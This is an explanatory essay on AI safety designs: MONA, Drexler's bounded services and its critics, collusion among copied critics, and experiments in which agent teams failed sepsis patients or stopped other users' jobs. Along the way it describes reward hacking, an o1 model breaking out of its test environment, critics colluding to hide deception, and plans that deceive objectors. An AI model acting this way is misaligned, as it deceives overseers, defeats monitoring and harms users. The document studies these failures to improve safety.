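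MONA leaves several problems to other methods. An agent can still cheat within one step, for instance by hard-coding the answers to tests, and it still gains from misleading the overseer about the action being evaluated. Developers have to choose steps small enough for someone to evaluate. MONA also removes only the incentive that comes from reinforcement learning, so a model that acquired a long-term goal elsewhere could keep it.

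MONA may also reduce performance. If the ratings accurately reflect how well an expert would do from each point onward, an agent trained perfectly with MONA does at least as well as the expert, and it can do better. But it will rarely learn a plan if the overseer can't see why the plan is good. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol that looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer would probably have given it a low rating. In Go, discouraging such a move only hurts performance, because the rules define winning exactly. When the reward is faulty, however, the overseer can't tell whether a baffling move that scores well is brilliant or a hack. Farquhar and colleagues developed MONA for systems whose strategies people can no longer check. They did not recommend it for the systems of 2025, because developers could mostly still detect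 and correct reward hacking in those systems.

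## Whether services can compete with general agents and stay safe in combination

Bounded services make AI safer only if developers build them and people use them. If general agents do the same work better or more cheaply, customers will probably choose the agents. If customers choose services instead, somebody has to combine thousands of them, and the combined system may not be safe even if each service is safe on its own.

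### Tools and agents

In 2011 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested that advanced AI could work like Google Maps. The program scores possible routes and displays the best one, and the driver decides whether to take it. He called this kind of system a tool, whereas an agent would do the same calculation and then act on the result.

Gwern Branwen, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, argues that tools will lose to agents on both cost and intelligence. The cost argument is that waiting for a person to approve a tool's suggestions slows the work. Suppose a design job takes nine hours of computation and one hour of human review. Dropping the review saves a tenth of the time. If the computation becomes 100 times faster, the job takes 1.09 hours, nearly all of it review, and dropping the review makes the job 12 times faster. A company therefore gains more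 from removing the reviewer as the AI improves. The reviewer may also stop improving the results. In chess tournaments that paired people with programs, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves, but from about 2007 human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as a misplaced click.

The intelligence argument is that a system learns better if it can choose what to do. An image classifier that has seen 99 dogs and one cat improves faster if it can choose to train on more cats. A network can also learn which parts of an input to examine, how long to compute and which settings to use in its own training. AlphaGo reached professional strength by predicting human moves and became superhuman only after it played games against itself. Gwern adds a short proof that agents are never worse than tools if they have enough data to learn when acting doesn't help, because an agent can always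 act as a tool and just answer.

Most of these choices happen inside a computation or a training run. AlphaGo chose moves on a board, and its goal ended with the game. Such examples show that learned choices improve AI, but they are weak evidence that lasting goals in the outside world improve it too. A service in Drexler's sense can be an agent as long as its task is limited, so it can have most of the advantages on Gwern's list. The cost argument is harder to answer. Drexler replies that basic AI research needs little human intervention, because its results don't affect the world directly, and that in applications people are there to decide what they want. This reply works for a footbridge, but much less well for share trading or air combat, where a competitor who removes the person can act first.

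*Tools want to become agents* raises a different worry. When someone asks a tool for the best plan to reach a goal with the resources available, the best plan may be to let the tool itself act, because it is one of those resources and probably the most capable one. People could still reject that plan, but they would have to accept a worse result.

### Drexler's case against general agents

Drexler's main answer is that general agents offer no compelling value. People want AI to drive a car, prove a theorem or care for a patient. None of these services needs every ability, and development services can add whatever is missing. Separate components are also easier to test and reuse.

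Drexler still expected somebody to build general agents unless others prevented it, and hoped that by then people would have used powerful services to prepare defences.

Wei Dai, who has written about AI risk since the 1990s, objected to that hope. If services can do everything an agent can, he saw no reason why somebody wouldn't connect a few of them into an agent straight away, leaving no time to prepare before agents arrived. Drexler had written that integrated, self-modifying agents would need conceptual breakthroughs, but Dai didn't see why joining existing parts should be so difficult. Dai also worried that a service able to design a dangerous technology could arrive before one able to foresee its effects on society, because the first may need only narrow technical skill while the second may need broad judgement.

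### Whether people can divide the work

In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), Richard Ngo accepts that AI services may replace people in most intellectually difficult jobs well before anyone builds a single system that outperforms people at nearly everything. But Ngo argues that powerful services are hard to make safe individually, while weak ones are hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent.

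On this view, many tasks don't divide neatly. While writing the criticism, Ngo had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and constantly revise it, using many kinds of background knowledge. It is hard to see how one service could understand the ideas while another wrote the essay. A unified system can learn its own internal divisions, which may be better than any that people would specify or even understand. People also use the same mental faculties for most tasks, so if a developer's services all needed those faculties, merging the services would save effort.

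Drexler replies that an agent needs ways to integrate its skills too, and that a system of services could use the same ones. He also expects few direct links between fields such as organic chemistry and ancient Greek. Services could therefore match an agent in principle, but they might not stay separate, because training them together to improve their performance may make the messages between them unreadable. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who summarised Drexler's report, predicted that at any given time, structured systems would handle the hardest tasks that AI could do. With more data and computing power, single trained systems would take over those tasks, and people would build new structures for harder ones.

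Ngo also expects businesses to replace people with AIs. A chief executive who can't improve on an AI's strategy, or on another AI's execution of it, has no reason to stay. The company may then give the combined system an open-ended goal such as maximising shareholder value. Drexler agrees that this would be dangerous and considers it more relevant than other threats. Shah thought that people would keep approving important decisions, as drivers follow a navigation program but still notice a closed road. Ngo answered that such a person is more like a board of directors ready to press a stop button.

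Ngo's last argument is that even if services come first, researchers might do better to keep working on unified agents, which may eventually overtake services and would be more dangerous. For example, cutting a 50% risk by a tenth removes 5 percentage points, while cutting a 5% risk by nine tenths removes 4.5. This argument assumes that work on services and work on agents are separate. But if capable services exist first, researchers can use them to supervise the agents that follow, which makes methods that need a strong supervisor more promising.

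### The forecasts at the end of 2026

In 2023 Drexler revisited the 2019 report in light of large language models and judged that its abstract picture still fitted well, although the report had not anticipated anything like them. Language models had learned a great deal about the world without acting in it, which lessened one worry about training agents in lifelike environments.

Other parts of the review were concessions. Language models showed how one system could have a wide range of abilities, which in Drexler's view significantly, though not decisively, weakened the argument that general agents would be too complex. They also suggested that general agents might be easier to build than Drexler had thought. And they could be prompted to act as an AI with dangerous goals, whatever they had been trained for. Dai's objection about joining existing parts therefore looks much stronger than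 it did in 2019.

As of the end of 2026, the leading public models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are all general-purpose, and companies sell them as agents. Fortune reported in December 2026 that OpenAI's personal agents can browse the web, send email and make purchases through accounts that the user connects. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a web supplement to a book on AI risk, says companies sell agents because users want them. It also argues that training a system to be more effective tends to make it more driven, and cites an OpenAI model, o1, that broke out of its test environment to fix broken tests. That incident shows initiative within a task, but it is much weaker evidence of a goal that outlasts the task.

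Large jobs, by contrast, have used many agents together. Anthropic's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (November 2026) describes how dozens of agents, under one researcher, wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) reports that OpenAI used many agents together to get its result on the Navier–Stokes equations, and that coding tools now come with teams of agents that share a task list.

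| Forecast | Who made it | At the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Many specialised systems will provide specialised services | Drexler | Mostly wrong about the systems, since one general model can fill many roles |
| General agents will offer no compelling value | Drexler | Wrong about demand, since agents are a leading product |
| Users will prefer agents to tools | Gwern | Largely right, although people still direct many large projects |
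| Difficult tasks won't divide into parts that people can specify | Ngo | Wrong for some very large tasks, open for others |
| People could easily build agents from available parts | Wei Dai | Right |

A formal proof is unusually easy to divide among agents, because each can work on a precisely stated lemma and a proof checker rejects faulty work no matter who wrote it. Other tasks are harder to divide. Paliskara and colleagues cite one study in which a single agent often matched a team of agents running on the same model, and another, covering 260 configurations, in which coordination lowered accuracy on tasks whose steps must be done in order. Work is still divided among agents, but most of them are copies of a general model, which affects how safe the combination is.

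### Whether the whole can act like one agent

A collection of rational parts need not have a utility function. Suppose three services vote on plans A, B and C. One ranks them A, B, C, another B, C, A, and the last C, A, B. Majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. The group's preferences are circular, so no utility function can represent them, even though each service's own preferences are transitive.

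This refutes the claim that a system of rational services must form one rational agent, but it doesn't make the system safe. For example, a planning service might take an hour to write a plan, and an execution service might carry out one step at a time. Neither has a long-term goal. But if a company runs them in a loop with the instruction to raise its share price, the pair will pursue that goal for as long as the loop runs.

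Dai asked why the time limit should make such a planner's output safe. A planner asked to cure cancer could use its hour to write a plan that includes deceiving anyone who might object. Shah conceded this, but noted that people or other services could find the dangerous steps in the plan, whereas a single opaque agent might never write its plan down. That is an advantage as long as somebody reads the plans. Dai expected people in a hurry to drop the readable version and have the planner write plans directly for the machine that executes them.

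Ngo sees a similar danger in any service that assigns work to the others. To learn to manage complex plans, it would need a broad understanding of the world and long training episodes. If it acquired a goal of its own, it could pursue that goal through the services it manages. Drexler would presumably split the manager into bounded services as well, so the disagreement is again about whether the work can be divided. In his report, Drexler accepts that services might together develop unintended, agent-like behaviour. He finds no clear line between agents and other systems, and calls for more research on how to avoid such behaviour.

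### Collusion among copies

Drexler's design depends on critics, so it would fail if they joined the systems they check in deceiving people. Drexler argues that developers can prevent such collusion, and lists five conditions that make collusion easier and five that make it harder. The last column of the table below applies these conditions to a system whose parts all run on one model.

| | Helps collusion | Hinders collusion | If every part is a copy of one model |
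|---|---|---|---|
| Number of systems | Few | Many | Adding copies helps little if they all decide alike |
| Effect of a defector | Some can defect without spoiling it | One defector exposes it | A lone defector is less likely |
| Similarity | Shared histories and aims | Different histories, opposed aims | Same training, with only prompts and information to tell them apart |
| Repetition | Repeated decisions that all can see | Single decisions, mostly hidden | Developers can erase memory, but a copy may predict the others without it |
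| Common knowledge | All know the situation | Each knows little of it | A copy may guess that the others are copies |

Suppose ten critics review a deceptive answer, and each has a 50% chance of staying silent. If they decide independently, all ten stay silent about once in 1,000 cases. If they always decide alike, all ten stay silent half the time, and adding 90 more critics changes nothing. Even if they decide alike in only a fifth of cases and independently in the rest, all ten stay silent about 10% of the time. A developer would then gain far more by making the critics less alike than by adding more of them.

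Drexler considers a worst case in which superintelligent systems deduce that others like themselves exist and reason their way into cooperating without exchanging a message. He answers that such systems would also deduce that some of the others are unlike them, including adversarial judges, and would see that deception is risky. This answer depends on the others being different, so it is much weaker when every judge is a copy of the system it judges.

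In 2023 Drexler added that developers can diversify language models by training and prompting, and that memory and communication are optional. A small experiment supports the claim about prompting. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents requested resources for up to eight jobs. The researchers put a number in each agent's prompt, either the same for the whole group or different for each member. With one model, Sol, groups completed an average of 5.12 jobs when they shared a number and 7.25 when their numbers differed. The total share of requests for one option, A, was almost the same in both conditions, so the numbers helped by making members of the same group choose differently. With Gemini the average rose from 5.50 to 7.25, but agents running on Haiku chose A every time.

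A trivial difference in the prompt can therefore make identical copies of some models behave differently, but have no effect on others. These agents were also only choosing resources. If training had given a model a general tendency to protect other AI systems, or to please whoever grades it, every copy might keep that tendency even with different prompts. Using models from different developers would be safer, though they too may share training data and methods.

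### Teams with a shared goal

Parts can also fail together without colluding. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams in which every agent ran on the same model. In the main team, a project manager divided the job into eight modules and gave one to each of eight coders, who could not message one another.

In one task, the agents built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Under the instructions, the program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less. Of 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so catching 95% meant treating at least 27, which would bring the average cost to $1,445 even if the program treated nobody else. No program could meet both targets, so the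 agents had to choose between safety and money. The researchers measured what share of the sepsis cases each program caught.

Teams of Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Anthropic models tested, caught a share about 59 percentage points lower than single agents did. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. In another task, where agents built a news recommender and popular articles were mostly misinformation, the gap was smallest for Mythos Preview, at 3 points, and ranged from 12 to 17 for the other models. Testing one agent is thus a poor guide to how a team of its copies will perform, and a team's good result on one task doesn't show that it will do well on another.

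The researchers had a language model read the transcripts and record whether any agent tested the complete program, noticed that it harmed patients, and tried to fix it. Teams did all three less often. Averaged over the models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on the sepsis task, but the advantage shrank to 4 points among runs that matched on these three behaviors. Srinivasan and colleagues conclude that responsibility had become diffuse, with each coder keeping to its own module and none looking after the whole program.

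The explanation is plausible, with two reservations. The model that read the transcripts had access to each run's outcome, which may have biased its judgements, although it had to support them with quotations. On the recommender task, the same behaviours consistently explained the gap for only one of the five models.

The attempted remedies matter for Drexler's design, which relies heavily on critics. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems in the whole system. Reviewers could only ask for changes to one module at a time. A group chat helped only some models. The best remedy combined a written safety specification with a safety lead, a coder who was responsible for the finished program and could change any file. This remedy works by giving one agent a much wider scope than the others, which is the sort of concentration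 that bounded services are supposed to avoid. The lead is still far from an open-ended agent, since its job ends with the project.

### Teams that serve different people

The coders had a common goal, but Paliskara and colleagues studied agents that each serve a different user and share a scarce resource. They compared these teams with a coordinator, a single agent that serves every user, in 77 scenarios. In one environment, between 4 and 16 researchers share a computing budget too small for all their jobs. In another, four programmers want their changes merged before a deadline, but there are too few machines to test every change. In a third, urgent patients call a fully booked clinic, and an agent must move a routine appointment to fit each of them in.

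| What the agents share | Opus 5 team | Opus 5 coordinator | Sonnet 5 team | Sonnet 5 coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget (share of best possible value) | 30% | 64% | 12% | 32% |
| Merge queue (share of best possible value) | 81% | 92% | 78% | 93% |
| Clinic (urgent patient seen in time, other patient rebooked) | 70.5% | 84.3% | 65.3% | 74.2% |

The agents in these teams could send messages. Without messages, the budget teams achieved only 7% and 2% of the best possible value. But in the clinic, where agents could also leave notes on patients' records, Opus 5 teams did better without direct messages, at 81.0% against 69.5% with them in the episodes that allowed a comparison.

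Many failures came from inaction. As budget teams grew from 4 to 16 agents, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%. In the harder clinic scenarios, facts about a patient's urgency arrived over several calls. For 80% of the patients that Opus 5 teams failed in those scenarios, some agent eventually had every relevant fact, but no agent made the booking in time.

Other agents overstepped by stopping or shrinking other users' computing jobs without consent. GPT and Qwen agents did this between 3.9 and 7.1 times per episode, Sonnet 5 agents did it 0.59 times, and Opus 5 agents never did. Episodes with such interference usually had better overall results, because an agent was setting priorities. A rule against interfering with other users' jobs protects each user, but it can leave the group worse off.

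Remedies worked here too, and some needed no central authority. Budget teams serving four or eight users did better than the coordinator when they had a lead told to rank jobs by value. In the merge queue, Opus 5 agents did about as well without a lead, once they knew the release manager's priorities. In the clinic, instructions to book urgent patients the same day, act on information from any caller and finish the booking before ending the call raised the Opus 5 teams to 95.3%. So services can coordinate well, but someone has to work out what each environment needs, and a remedy for a clinic may not help in a merge queue.

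### An economy of agents

*Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), by Nenad Tomašev and co-workers at Google DeepMind, starts from the possibility that a network of agents could reach artificial general intelligence, meaning roughly human-level ability across most tasks, before any single system does. The agents would trade skills, with one finding documents, another extracting figures and a third running the analysis. This "patchwork AGI" is close to Drexler's idea that general intelligence could belong to a whole collection of services, but Tomašev's team treats it mainly as a danger that tests of individual agents would miss.

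They propose that agents deal with one another inside a controlled market, with limits on what can pass between it and the outside world. The proposal has four layers of protection. First, the market's rules can make agents pay for harm to others, keep records of their reputations and halt trading when something goes wrong. Second, each agent must meet basic safety standards before it joins, including that people can interrupt it. Third, monitors watch the whole network and look for groups of agents whose combined abilities are approaching general intelligence. Fourth, law and regulation outside the market settle who is liable for damage that many agents cause together.

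Some of this would address the failures in the budget experiments. If agents had to pay for computing time, those with unimportant jobs would have a reason to hold back, and no agent would need to stop another's work. But what users pay depends on what they can afford as well as what they need, so the same rule in the clinic might give the appointment to a richer patient over one who needs it more. Reputation can also mislead, because a thousand agents with separate, spotless records may all run on one model and share a flaw that hasn't shown up yet. A market would therefore need to track which model each agent uses.

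Somebody has to notice the harm before trading can be halted. The sepsis teams probably would not have set off an alarm, because each coder did the assigned work and most of the damage appeared only when the finished program ran on real data. Tomašev's team has not tested its framework in a working market, so it is unknown whether monitors could recognise a dangerous combination of agents before it acted.
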